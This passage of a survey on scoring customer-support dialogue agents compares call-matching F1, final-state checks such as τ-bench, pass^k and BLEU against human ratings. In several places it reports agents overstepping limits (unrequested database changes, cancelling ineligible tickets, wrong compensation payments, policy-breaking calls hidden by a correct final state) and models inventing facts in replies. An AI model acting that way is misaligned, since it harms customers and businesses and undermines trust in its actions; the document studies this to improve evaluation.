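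Counting turns that need no call as successes can greatly inflate a score. Zhang and colleagues measured how often their system's call was right in every detail on a large public set of conversations. The figure was 0.829 over all turns but 0.431 over the turns where a call was due. Even if the system made no mistakes on the other turns, these figures imply that at most 30 percent of turns needed a call, so a system that never called anything would have scored at least 0.70 over all turns. Including the turns that needed no call also narrowed their system's lead over the best rival from 6.7 points to 1.7.

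F1 avoids this particular inflation because its formula has no term for calls that the system rightly did not make. The problem returns when someone computes F1 for each conversation and averages the results. Take three conversations:

- The first needs one call, and the system makes it, for an F1 of 1.
- The second needs nine calls, and the system makes three of them and no others, for an F1 of 0.5.
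- The third needs no calls, and the system makes none, so its F1 is 0 divided by 0.

The average F1 is 0.83 if the scorer counts the third conversation as 1, 0.75 if it leaves the conversation out, and 0.50 if it counts it as 0. Pooling all the calls before computing F1 gives 0.57 in all three cases, because there are four matches, four calls made and ten calls required, and 2 × 4 / (4 + 10) = 0.57. Pooling gives more weight to long conversations, while averaging weights every conversation equally. Either method is defensible, but researchers should report which one they used.

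### What F1 hides

Suppose two support systems take a test that requires 20 lookups. System A makes 16 of them and no other calls. System B makes all 20 but also issues 5 refunds it should not have issued.

| | Matches | Unwanted calls | Missed calls | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 16 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| System B | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

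System A leaves four customers without an answer, and they will probably ask again or ask for a human agent. System B issues refunds it shouldn't, which loses the company money, but customers might prefer it because people seldom complain about getting a refund.

Printing precision and recall beside F1 separates these two systems. There is also a weighted version of the score, F-beta, which can favour precision:

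F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 0.5, System A scores 0.95 and System B scores 0.83. But F-beta still penalizes a needless lookup as much as a needless refund. Scoring lookups and changes separately, and reporting unwanted changes as a plain count, is safer.

Unwanted changes are not rare in tests. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran agents built on GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini through airline and retail tasks. Without extra safeguards, the agents changed the database in 11.1 percent of conversations when the task called for no change. The rate was 19.3 percent for the airline and 0.8 percent for the shop, whose rules are simpler. In the other airline study, mentioned above, the rule-checking program blocked 33 attempted changes, including 14 cancellations of tickets that did not qualify and 8 compensation payments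 of the wrong amount. Both experiments used older or simulated set-ups, and a current model may do better, but the airline result is a reason to count calls that make unwanted changes separately.

### Whether to call, which function, which arguments

Some published tests go further and score each decision behind a call. *Automated test generation to evaluate tool-augmented LLMs as conversational AI agents* (Arcadinho, Aparício and Almeida, 2024) presents ALMITA, a customer-support test built at Zendesk, a support software company. GPT-4 wrote support procedures and sample conversations that follow them, and two people removed the faulty ones. The team split the remaining 192 conversations into 1,420 steps. At each step, the system sees the conversation so far and must produce the next reply or call.

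ALMITA first checks whether the system replied when a reply was due and called a function when a call was due. When a call was due and the system made one, it checks the function, and when the function was right, it checks the arguments. Replies must be similar enough to the expected one by BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words with a language model. A step counts as correct only if everything in it is right, and a conversation only if all its steps are. In percent:

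| | GPT-4o | Mistral-NeMo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied when a reply was due | 92.7 | 92.0 | 53.2 |
| Called when a call was due | 96.7 | 89.8 | 98.1 |
| Right function | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| Right arguments | 92.2 | 92.1 | 93.0 |
| Whole step correct | 88.9 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Whole conversation correct | 14.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 |

GPT-4 scored highest on every measure of how well it handled required calls, but lower than both other models on whole steps. It called a function in nearly half the steps where it should have answered the customer, and these errors don't show up when only the steps that needed a call are scored.

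GPT-4o failed about 165 of 192 conversations but only 11.1 percent of steps, or about 158 of 1,420. It can have failed more conversations than steps only if some steps count towards several conversations, or if the two rows use different averages. Arcadinho and colleagues say that some of their metrics may be too strict, because a procedure often allows more than one acceptable next step. They collected no human ratings of the systems, so we don't know how many of the failed conversations would have bothered a customer.

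NL-ToD is a system that learns to converse and make calls from plain conversation records. Mosharrof and Siddique (2024), in *Training Zero-Shot Generalizable End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog System...*, scored it on five points:

- whether it called when it should
- whether it chose the right function
- whether it used the right parameter names
- whether it gave the right values
- whether the complete call was correct

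On the public collection that Zhang and colleagues used, the largest version scored between 88 and 97 percent on each of the first four measures and 64 percent on the last. A call with five parameters fails the last measure if even one value is wrong.

The choice between name-only and full matching would also change which model ranks first on a second collection, BiToD. The version built on Flan-T5 scored higher than the one built on GPT-2 on when to make a call (98.5 against 93.5 percent), which function to choose and which parameters to name. But the GPT-2 version got 83.2 percent of complete calls right, against 73.8 percent for the Flan-T5 version.

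Mosharrof and Siddique also report BLEU, another automatic score, which ranks GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo differently from the call score. On 1,000 sampled turns from the first collection, GPT-4-turbo had a higher BLEU (4.4 against 3.4 on the 0 to 100 scale) but made fewer complete calls correctly (25.7 against 32.3 percent). Most of the gap in correct calls came from turns where GPT-4-turbo made no call at all. Both BLEU scores are so low that the difference between them may mean little.

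Neither ALMITA nor NL-ToD separates calls that a customer would object to from calls that merely differ from the record. In sample outputs, Mosharrof and Siddique noticed that OpenAI's models often made a call without first confirming the details with the user. They treated this as a fault, but judges in an earlier study were more forgiving.

### Where people disagree with the call score

Liu and Lane (2017), in *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network Model with Belief Tracking...*, built a restaurant-search system that tracks what the customer wants. Its per-response accuracy, the share of its outputs (both replies and API calls) that match the reference, was 52.8 percent. Ten human judges found 73.6 percent of its responses appropriate.

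Some of the difference came from API calls. When a customer asked for an expensive Italian restaurant in the south of town, the system immediately made the correct lookup. In the reference, the system first asked something like "did you say the south of town?", so the metric counted the lookup as an error. The judges reasonably accepted it because the search did no harm and the customer got an answer one turn sooner. The confirming question made more sense in the original conversations than it would in a text chat because they were spoken, and a system can easily mishear speech.

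The 20.8-point difference between the metric and the judges is larger than the 11.7 points that separate the best and worst of the five systems in Liu and Lane's comparison, so the order could change if people rated all five. It might not, since the judges saw only one system and might have been just as generous to the others.

Whether a system should confirm before making a call depends on what the call does. It can look up restaurants efficiently without asking, but returning a customer's order that way breaks the policy in τ-bench's shop and would annoy a real customer who only wanted to know the price of a return. A call score with one fixed reference can't account for this unless someone marks which calls need confirmation.

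TicketTalk avoids the fixed reference by asking people to judge the calls. Byrne and colleagues trained versions of one model on between 5,000 and 21,000 conversations about buying cinema tickets. Raters saw a conversation and the model's next call. They judged whether all the actions, their details and their order made sense at that point, which is close to precision, and whether any action was missing, which is close to recall. Raters judged 1,000 such cases per model, with three ratings per case, and also judged the calls that human annotators had written for the same cases.

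| Training conversations | Model's calls rated correct | Human-written calls rated correct | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 95.2% | 97.4% | 56 |
| 7,500 | 95.2% | 97.7% | 59 |
| 10,000 | 97.1% | 94.6% | 61 |
| 21,000 | 93.9% | 93.6% | 60 |
| 10,000, without general pre-training | 72.8% | 94.6% | 51 |

(The abstract gives 93.9 percent for the 10,000-conversation model, a figure that belongs to the 21,000 model in the table of results.)

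Raters rejected between 2 and 6 percent of the human-written calls. In those cases, scoring by exact match against the human-written call would count a correct system call as wrong. The rejection rate also varies by four points between sets of cases, which is more than the gap between the best and worst of the four pre-trained models. The ratings therefore can't reliably rank those four, but they do clearly separate the model without pre-training from the others, as does BLEU.

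Byrne and colleagues' TicketTalk paper reports BLEU alongside these ratings, but no F1 score for the calls. Few studies report both call F1 and human ratings for the same group of systems. ALMITA and NL-ToD report detailed call scores but no ratings, and Liu and Lane had people judge only one system. There is good evidence that exact matching rejects calls people accept, but very little on how often this changes which system ranks first.

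### Checking the final state of the database

The other solution is to check the effects of the calls instead of matching the calls themselves. τ-bench does this automatically by comparing the final database with the changes that an annotator has listed as required for the task. A language model plays the customer, with instructions specific enough that only one outcome is correct. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found such simulated customers to be an unreliable proxy for real users.

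One task has a customer named Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can only do one, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The right outcome is a single change, the return of the bottle to her credit card. The agent's replies must also contain "54.04" and "41.64". It passes only if both parts hold:

reward = (database correct, 0 or 1) × (required text present, 0 or 1)

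The agent may look things up in any order, repeat a lookup or ask an extra question. The scorer no longer has to make most of the choices that F1 requires, and the lookup that was marked wrong under Liu and Lane's metric would not lower the agent's score.

τ-bench also measures consistency. Its pass^k score is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds c times in n attempts, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. With three successes in four attempts, pass^1 is 0.75 and pass^2 is 3/6, or 0.5. Guy (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, applies this to 507 business workflows with a similar check on the final state. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5 percent on one attempt and 47.5 percent on all twenty, while Kimi-K3 fell from 57.4 to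 17.6. The two models are 9 points apart on a single attempt and 30 points apart over twenty. Guy also found that many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid changes to the data, so successful-looking calls were a poor guide to whether the job was finished.

The τ-bench tests have grown, and scores on them have risen. In the 2024 paper, the best model, GPT-4o, completed 61.2 percent of the retail tasks and 35.2 percent of the airline tasks. Barres, the first-listed developer of the second version, dates it to June 2025 and the third to March 18, 2026. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that the second version's telecom tasks include steps only the customer can carry out, so the agent has to talk the customer through them. The third version adds voice calls, a domain where the agent must search for information, and corrected tasks. Sierra, which develops the tests, reported that in spring 2026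 the best text models scored about 85 percent and the best voice agent 67 percent, up from 30 percent the previous August. The new banking tasks were much harder, and Sierra reported room to improve by about 63 points. The corrected tasks probably account for part of the rise since 2024, and models released since the spring will have changed the figures again.

### What the final state leaves out

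A check on the final state is only as reliable as its answer key. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, in 24 of the 50 tasks in the original τ-bench airline set. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task in τ²-bench, the second version, where a customer cancels two reservations and asks what her other flights cost. The agent made all five expected calls, left the database in the correct state and correctly told her $708, the sum of $402 and $306, but it failed because the answer key required the text "1628".

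Refusals cause the opposite error. When the right response is to refuse a request, the database should not change, so an agent that does nothing leaves it in the correct state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returned immediately passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail ones. GPT-4o passed fewer of the airline tasks, 35.2 percent. A company that builds its own test should run a do-nothing agent first and report that agent's score beside every other score.

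The final state also doesn't show how the agent got there. τ-bench describes a pass as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. For example, an agent might issue a return without the customer's explicit consent, and the database would still end up correct if she wanted the return. Im cites an audit by Rabinovich and colleagues of the airline tasks in τ²-bench, which found that 8 to 17 percent of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final state was right. An agent that never checks whether a ticket is refundable will pass if the ticket happens to be refundable, but will fail when another customer has a non-refundable one.

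Im compared the check with human judgement. Two annotators read 120 conversations from τ²-bench without seeing any automatic verdict. Weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations in the study, the benchmark's own score agreed with them 82 percent of the time on whether the agent handled the task correctly. In 7 percent of conversations it passed an agent that the annotators failed, and in 11 percent it failed one that they passed. On whether the agent had kept to the policy, agreement was 65 percent, a little worse than a rule that answers "yes" every time. The annotators agreed with each other on that question in only 74 percent of conversations, even after a second attempt. They were Im and a colleague, so their shared habits may have shaped the labels. Still, 82 percent on task success is respectable, and a language model that judged the same transcripts reached only 58 percent.

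A company's real conversations have no correct end state on file, but Im's simplest check doesn't need one. It records only whether the type of request should lead to a change and whether a change took place. It agreed with the annotators on task success 77 percent of the time and caught all 11 forbidden changes in the sample. In an afternoon, a support team could list which types of refund, cancellation and address requests should lead to a change. The check can't detect a refund of the wrong amount, so the team would also need to check the arguments.

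*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) combines the approaches. Each of its 555 business tasks has its own set of checks, which can cover the actions, their arguments and order, the reply, the records that should change and those that must not. An agent passes a task only if it meets every check, and sixteen systems scored between 64 and 84 percent. Because the benchmark checks order only where the task requires it, it accepts harmless reorderings that exact matching would reject and catches ordering errors that a final-state comparison can miss. However, the checks must be written for every task.

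None of these checks measures the customer's time or patience. Sierra notes that agents feel slower and less trustworthy to users when they need more turns, searches and calls, yet an agent that reaches the right state after twenty messages passes just like one that needs four. This may partly explain why Zhou and colleagues' test users rated so many conversations that passed τ-bench's check as less than fully successful.

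## What happened when BLEU was compared with human ratings

Researchers have compared BLEU with human ratings at two levels, which can give different answers. Some researchers asked people to rate single replies, then checked whether replies with higher BLEU scores also got better ratings. Others asked people to judge several whole systems and compared the resulting ranking with the BLEU ranking. A company choosing a chatbot needs to know how whole systems compare, but the best-known warning about BLEU in dialogue comes from ratings of single replies.

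### Ratings of single replies

Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, tested BLEU on open conversation, where no task defines a right answer. They used Twitter exchanges and technical-support chats between users of the Ubuntu operating system. For 20 conversations from each collection, they assembled five candidate replies: one drawn at random from elsewhere, two picked by retrieval programs, one written by a neural network and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the replies from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues excluded two volunteers whose ratings agreed poorly with the rest.

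The table gives Spearman's rho between each score and the ratings, calculated from 100 replies per collection. BLEU-1 counts single words only, BLEU-2 counts words and pairs, and BLEU-4 is the usual version.

| | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Half the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The last row shows that the raters clearly agreed on which replies were good, so disagreement among them doesn't explain BLEU's poor results. The replies ranged from random sentences to human answers, which a useful score should have separated easily. On the Ubuntu chats, which are the closest to customer support, none of the BLEU figures differs reliably from zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that a correct technical answer contains specific terms that their models seldom produced.

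Even BLEU-4's correlation of 0.34 with human ratings on Twitter is weaker evidence than it seems. Only four replies had a BLEU-4 score above a billionth, so smoothing decided the order of nearly all the others, and BLEU-4 behaved like a noisy version of BLEU-2. When Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and common words such as "the", the correlation for BLEU-2 fell from 0.36 to 0.20. BLEU also penalised differences in length that barely affected the ratings. Replies that differed from the reference by six words or more had an average BLEU-1 of 0.10, against 0.17 for the others, but the two groups' average ratings were almost the same (2.57 and 2.66).

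Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better in systems where one component decides what to say and another only phrases it, because phrasing a given message is close to translation. They added that this still needed to be tested.

Sharma, El Asri and colleagues (2017), in *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation*, ran the test a year later on two collections of restaurant conversations, DSTC2 and Restaurants. Each program received a coded message such as inform(food = Chinese) and had to turn it into a sentence. For 20 messages from each collection, raters saw the stored sentence and the sentences of four programs, and scored each from 1 to 5 for how well it suited the message. Sharma and colleagues announce in their abstract that automatic scores agree with people more strongly in task-oriented dialogue than in open conversation.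 Their results for BLEU are harder to summarise:

| | DSTC2, Spearman | DSTC2, Pearson | Restaurants, Spearman | Restaurants, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | −0.317 | 0.583 | 0.069 | 0.277 |
| BLEU-4 | −0.318 | 0.461 | 0.105 | 0.255 |
| METEOR | 0.295 | 0.582 | 0.353 | 0.489 |
| Half the raters against the other half | 0.810 | 0.984 | 0.653 | 0.857 |

The claim that these scores correlate more strongly with human ratings on restaurant dialogue than on Twitter holds for METEOR, a word-overlap score that also accepts synonyms and other forms of the same word. For BLEU it holds only by Pearson's correlation, and not consistently. By Spearman's rho, BLEU did worse on both restaurant collections than it had on Twitter. On DSTC2, replies with higher BLEU tended to get lower ratings. On Restaurants, rho was between 0.07 and 0.11 for the four versions of BLEU, which is indistinguishable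 from zero with 100 sentences.

### How Pearson and Spearman can have opposite signs

Six made-up replies show how this can happen:

| Reply | BLEU | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 1.5 |

Pearson's correlation is 0.98 because reply 6 is far below the others on both scores, so a straight line through it and the cluster of good replies fits well. Spearman's rho is −0.14 because it depends only on rank order, and BLEU ranks the five good replies in exactly the reverse order of the human ratings.

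The restaurant data probably contained few bad sentences, since raters gave most sentences the top score of 5 and the BLEU scores were very high too. On DSTC2, a program that picked at random among stored sentences with the same kind of message reached a BLEU of 81 on the 0 to 100 scale, where MultiWOZ systems mostly get 15 to 23. With so few bad sentences, Pearson's correlation depends mainly on whether BLEU scores them low, and Spearman's rho depends mainly on how BLEU orders the good ones. On a charitable reading, BLEU could separate bad sentences from good ones but could not distinguish a good sentence from a slightly better one, a distinction that someone choosing between two decent chatbots needs.

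Sharma and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to the references, since DSTC2 has one reference sentence per message and Restaurants has two. That can't be the whole explanation, because METEOR used the same single reference on DSTC2 and got a rho of +0.295, and four other scores came within 0.005 of that. The four versions of BLEU all got −0.317 or −0.318. This uniformity within each group suggests that the sign depends on some small difference in how BLEU orders near-perfect sentences, and I would not read the negative sign as evidence that people dislike replies with high BLEU.

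The two collections differ in how their sentences were written as well as in the number of references. The DSTC2 sentences came from an older dialogue system's templates, while people wrote the Restaurants sentences. Recomputing the Restaurants scores with only one of the two references would have isolated the effect of the number of references.

The rater pool was also small. Sharma and colleagues recruited 18 people and dropped seven whose kappa with other raters was below 0.1. Among the remaining 11, only about half of the pairs had a kappa above 0.3, compared with 89 percent above 0.4 in the study by Liu and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues recommend METEOR over BLEU for task-oriented dialogue. Their test also covers only how a program words its reply, not whether it looks up the right order, because every program received the correct content in advance.

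### The DSTC9 challenge

A research challenge is a better test of whole systems because many teams build for the same task and the organisers score them in the same way. *Beyond Domain APIs* (Kim, Eric and colleagues, 2021) describes one that Amazon's Alexa researchers ran within the ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC9). The task resembles much of customer service. For example, a traveller asks whether she can bring her dog to the hotel. The answer is on a page of frequently asked questions, but the booking software has no function that provides it. The system has to detect that the question needs such a page, pick the right entry from about 12,000, and write a reply from it.

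Twenty-four teams submitted 105 entries. The organisers computed 14 automatic scores for each entry, eight of which measured word overlap between the system's reply and a human one. They ranked the entries on each score, then combined the results by averaging the reciprocals of each entry's ranks (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third). People then rated the best entry from each of the top 12 teams. Three crowd workers scored each reply from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, seeing only the conversation, and three scored it for accuracy, with the correct FAQ entry beside it. The official ranking used the average of the appropriateness and accuracy scores.

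Spearman's rho between the automatic scores and that ranking came out as follows:

| Automatic score | Rho with the human ranking |
|---|---|
| Picked the right FAQ entry first | 0.86 |
| Noticed that the question needed an entry (F1) | 0.77 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.65 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.46 |

Kim and colleagues report the first three values. The last comes from applying the formula for rho to the BLEU-4 scores and human ranks they publish, and with 12 systems a value of 0.46 could easily be due to chance. So the DSTC9 result that people quote in BLEU's favour is for BLEU-1, which counts single words. BLEU-4, the version most dialogue papers report, did worse.

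Team 10 ranked ninth of the 12 on BLEU-1, which didn't capture how well it picked the right entry. It ranked second on that measure and third with the raters. Team 11 ranked third on BLEU-4 but tenth with the raters.

Two features of the design affect the 0.65 correlation in opposite directions. Kim and colleagues adjusted both the BLEU scores and the human ratings for how well each system noticed the questions that needed an FAQ entry. A system that overlooked many of them lost points on both, which pushes the correlation up. But the raters saw only systems that had already done well on automatic scores. The finalists' BLEU-1 scores ran from 35.2 to 38.6 and their average ratings from 4.13 to 4.39, while the organisers' baseline had 30.3 and 3.83. BLEU did separate the baseline from the finalists, so it would probably have agreed better with people if the weak entries had been included.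 The finalists' ratings were also very close, and Kim and colleagues mark only the winner's lead as statistically significant, so part of the disagreement below first place may be noise in the human ranking.

### The reversal in DSTC10

The next round, DSTC10, kept the task but moved it to spoken conversations that a speech recogniser had transcribed. Sixteen teams took part. Thulke, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Task-oriented Document-Grounded Dialog Systems by HLTPR@RWTH for DSTC9 and DSTC10*, who entered both rounds, list the five teams that raters liked best:

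| Team | BLEU-1 | Right FAQ entry first (%) | Accuracy | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B10 | 16.2 | 79.3 | 3.49 | 3.35 |
| B04 | 33.8 | 74.8 | 3.34 | 3.30 |
| B08 (Thulke and colleagues) | 40.1 | 71.0 | 3.34 | 3.26 |
| B14 | 27.1 | 62.0 | 3.29 | 3.28 |
| B02 | 37.3 | 69.3 | 3.29 | 3.23 |
| Baseline from DSTC9 | 11.5 | 45.8 | 2.74 | 2.79 |
| Human replies | | | 3.58 | 3.48 |

The winner had the lowest BLEU-1 of the five systems, less than half that of the third-place system, which came first in the official automatic ranking. Across all the finalists, the correlation (rho) between BLEU-1 and the ratings was −0.29 for appropriateness and −0.02 for accuracy. METEOR and ROUGE-L, which also measure overlap with the human reply, correlated no better with the ratings.

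Thulke and colleagues conclude that overlap scores are unsuitable, at least for judging whether a reply accurately reflects the FAQ entry, even though BLEU ranked their own system first. They attribute the reversal between BLEU and the human ratings mainly to style. Their system imitated the spoken manner of the reference replies, which raised the overlap but did not seem to matter to the raters.

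The result looks better or worse depending on which systems are compared. Among the five teams in the table, rho between BLEU-1 and the average rating is −0.5. Adding the two baseline systems that the organisers also had rated raises it to +0.43, because both have very low BLEU scores and very low ratings. BLEU could separate poor systems from most competitive ones here too, but the winner's score of 16.2 was much closer to the baselines' 11.5 and 12.5 than to its rivals' scores, so a developer who discarded every system below 20 would have lost the best one.

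Thulke and colleagues also compared each reply with the FAQ entry instead of the human reply. In DSTC10, word overlap with the entry had a rho of 0.90 with appropriateness and 0.88 with accuracy. For the DSTC9 finalists whose outputs were public, rho was 0.30 with appropriateness and 0.80 with accuracy. The link with accuracy is more believable because it held in both rounds, and it is to be expected when raters had the entry on the screen. Thulke and colleagues point out that a weakness of the score is that it favours systems that copy the entry word for word.

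### Where BLEU and people agreed

Some researchers have reported good agreement between BLEU and human ratings. *Taskmaster-1* (Byrne, Krishnamoorthi and colleagues, 2019) introduced 13,215 conversations about tasks such as ordering pizza and booking a car repair. The researchers trained several models to write the next reply and had people judge the three with the best automatic scores. For 500 unfinished conversations, three crowd workers ranked the three models' replies by relevance. People also rated replies, each shown on its own, for appropriateness on a scale from 1 to 5.

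| Model | BLEU | Place in the human ranking | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 6.11 | 1 | 3.22 |
| LSTM with attention | 5.12 | 2 | 3.51 |
| Convolution | 5.09 | 3 | 2.89 |

BLEU and the human ranking put the three systems in the same order, and Byrne and colleagues describe the correlation as strong. With only six possible orders, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in six, and two of the BLEU scores are 0.03 apart. The ratings put a different system first, the LSTM model, but the paper doesn't mention this when it concludes that automatic scores and people agree well. Agreement among the workers was low for both methods. Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa, was 0.29 for the rankings and 0.21 for the ratings. The ranking is slightly more trustworthy on that basis, so the study is weak evidence for BLEU.

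Nekvinda and Dušek (2022) ran a better-designed comparison on the MultiWOZ dataset. In *AARGH! End-to-end Retrieval-Generation for Task-Oriented Dialog*, they built systems that look up a human reply from a similar stored conversation and pass it to the model as a hint. Their single-network version, AARGH, had a light-copying setting, which repeated the hint word for word in 14 percent of replies, and a heavy-copying setting, which did so in 85 percent. Five linguists, who could see the conversation so far and the database results, ranked the replies of four systems at 346 points in 50 conversations.

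| System | BLEU | Inform | Success | Mean human rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without hints | 18.6 | 77.0 | 66.4 | 2.03 |
| Model with a separate look-up component | 17.6 | 80.9 | 68.8 | 1.99 |
| AARGH, light copying | 17.3 | 81.2 | 69.5 | 1.91 |
| AARGH, heavy copying | 12.1 | 89.6 | 70.7 | 2.30 |

The heavy-copying system ranked last on BLEU and in the linguists' ranking, but first on the Inform and Success rates, which measure task success automatically. Only its last place was statistically significant in the human ranking, so the reversed order of the other three systems means little. The heavy-copying system often gave inappropriate replies. In one example, a customer asks for a taxi to a named noodle bar, and the system asks for her destination.

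However, the linguists ranked the system that copied heavily first at 37.9 percent of the points, slightly more often than the model without hints, and last at 24.6 percent, far more often than any other system. An average hides this unevenness, whether the scores come from people or a program. Each linguist also saw different conversations, so it is unknown how much they would have agreed.

In these cases, as in DSTC9, the systems had learned from the same conversations, and BLEU could distinguish one that was clearly worse. The Google study of cinema-ticket assistants fits the same pattern.

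### Language models with low BLEU and high ratings

A general language model that has never seen the clerks' replies has little reason to word things as they did. Chung, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023), in *InstructTODS*, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on MultiWOZ without any training on it. Their system asks the model to describe what the customer wants in plain language, turns that into database queries, repeats them until it has an answer, and then writes the reply. They compared it with systems trained on the dataset:

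| System | BLEU | Inform | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GALAXY (trained) | 18.10 | 91.0 | 86.1 |
| PPTOD (trained) | 16.44 | 89.2 | 84.8 |
| AuGPT (trained) | 15.56 | 86.1 | 76.2 |
| UBAR (trained) | 15.05 | 91.9 | 82.1 |
| SOLOIST (trained) | 13.58 | 88.8 | 84.3 |
| Language model given the whole database | 3.95 | 94.9 | 82.2 |
| InstructTODS | 3.94 | 90.7 | 76.2 |

InstructTODS scores far below every trained system on BLEU. Three annotators rated 50 replies from each of several systems on a four-point scale for how informative, helpful and human they were. They rated InstructTODS above GALAXY and PPTOD on all three. They also rated it above the clerks' own replies on helpfulness and humanness, although those replies are the references and would therefore get a perfect BLEU score.

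Fifty replies is a small sample, and a polite, detailed reply can look helpful even when it is wrong. A single expert checked the names and facts in the replies and found that 11 percent of those from InstructTODS were made up. The share was about twice as high for the model that received the whole database, yet the annotators rated that model the most informative. The study therefore shows that people preferred how the language models' replies read, but it doesn't establish that the models would have served customers better. The Success rate, ten points below GALAXY's, suggests they might not have.

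A separate table in *InstructTODS* compares GPT-4, when it is told what content to express, with eight trained systems. GPT-4's BLEU is 6.12, against 11 to 20 for the others, but it scores 89.66 in a column headed as human preference, where the best of the others scores 70.35. The preference scores come from USL-H, a program that estimates how much people would like a reply. Chung and colleagues call it an automatic score in the text, but a reader who sees only the table could easily mistake it for a survey. The evidence from people comes from the 50-reply comparison.

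Results from live users are more mixed. *JMultiWOZ* (Ohashi, Hirai and colleagues, 2024) introduced a Japanese counterpart of MultiWOZ and compared two models trained on it, T5-base and T5-large, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were given a few examples in the prompt. Each of 161 people talked to one system about a travel errand, said whether the errand had succeeded, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. For comparison, the paper quotes earlier results on the English MultiWOZ.

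| System | BLEU | Errand succeeded (%) | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese: T5-large | 49.68 | 75.0 | 3.82 |
| Japanese: T5-base | 42.31 | 65.8 | 3.55 |
| Japanese: GPT-4 | 15.76 | 57.1 | 3.02 |
| Japanese: GPT-3.5 | 12.91 | 24.4 | 1.95 |
| English: T5-base | 17.04 | 66.7 | 3.72 |
| English: GPT-3.5 | 6.77 | 57.1 | 4.05 |

In Japanese, the four systems ranked in the same order on BLEU, success and satisfaction. Any two of these scores would produce the same order by chance one time in 24. This is the clearest agreement in the studies discussed here, and the ratings come from people who used the systems themselves. In English, GPT-3.5 had the lower BLEU score and the higher satisfaction rating. However, only about 40 people tried each system, so a rating gap of a third of a point may be due to chance, and the English BLEU scores and ratings come from different papers.

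Still, comparing the two languages suggests why BLEU and human ratings ranked the systems in the same order in Japanese. GPT-3.5 scored far below T5-base on BLEU in both languages, but people rated it lower only in Japanese, where it failed three out of four tasks. Its BLEU score was low whether or not it was failing, so the agreement in Japanese looks like a coincidence, with unfamiliar wording lowering the BLEU score and failed tasks lowering the human ratings. Both GPT models are now several generations old. A current model would probably fail fewer Japanese tasks, but that would not necessarily raise its BLEU score.

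### The BLEU score of human replies

People can prefer a machine's reply to the reference, so it helps to know how well people score on BLEU. Human scores are available for one dataset of 3,031 conversations with an assistant for drivers about calendars, weather and navigation. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested their model on it in *Task-Oriented Conversation Generation Using Heterogeneous Memory Networks* and reprinted the human scores from the 2017 paper that introduced the data. Entity F1 applies the F1 formula to the facts in the replies, such as addresses, times and distances.

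| | BLEU | Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 13.5 | 60.7 |
| Model of Lin and colleagues | 14.46 | 43.1 |
| Mem2Seq | 12.06 | 31.1 |
| Basic network with attention | 11.19 | 35.6 |
| Basic network | 11.07 | 30.5 |

The best model scored a point higher than people on BLEU but 17.6 points lower on entity F1, which measures whether responses contain the right facts. The gap in entity F1 was widest in navigation, where people scored 55.2 and the model 32.3. In one exchange, a driver asked for the address of a petrol station. The basic network with attention gave the right address but said the station was seven miles away, although the database listed it as two miles away.

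No one rated the replies in this comparison, so it doesn't show how people would rank the systems. It does show that a high BLEU score doesn't guarantee accurate replies, because on this dataset a system could pass the human level while getting many more facts wrong than a person would. Lin and colleagues concede that automatic scores can't capture the variety of human expression, but they defend BLEU for comparing similar models that learn their phrasing from the same data. Most of the agreement between BLEU and people comes from comparisons of that kind. DSTC10 shows the limits of this defence, because a difference in style was enough to upset the ranking of teams with the same task.

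### The orders side by side

The table lists the comparisons in which people judged whole systems, with the best system first in each order.

| Study | Systems | BLEU order | Human order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrne and colleagues, Taskmaster-1 | 3 trained models | Transformer, LSTM, convolution | Ranking: the same. Ratings: LSTM, Transformer, convolution |
| Kim and colleagues, DSTC9 | 12 finalists (top five shown) | BLEU-1: teams 3, 19, 18, 13, 15 | Teams 19, 3, 10, 15, 17 |
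| Thulke and colleagues, DSTC10 | 5 teams with the best ratings | BLEU-1: B08, B02, B04, B14, B10 | B10, B04, B08, B14, B02 |
| Nekvinda and Dušek, MultiWOZ | 4 systems, 3 of them with hints | No hints, separate look-up, light copying, heavy copying | Light copying, separate look-up, no hints (too close to call), then heavy copying |
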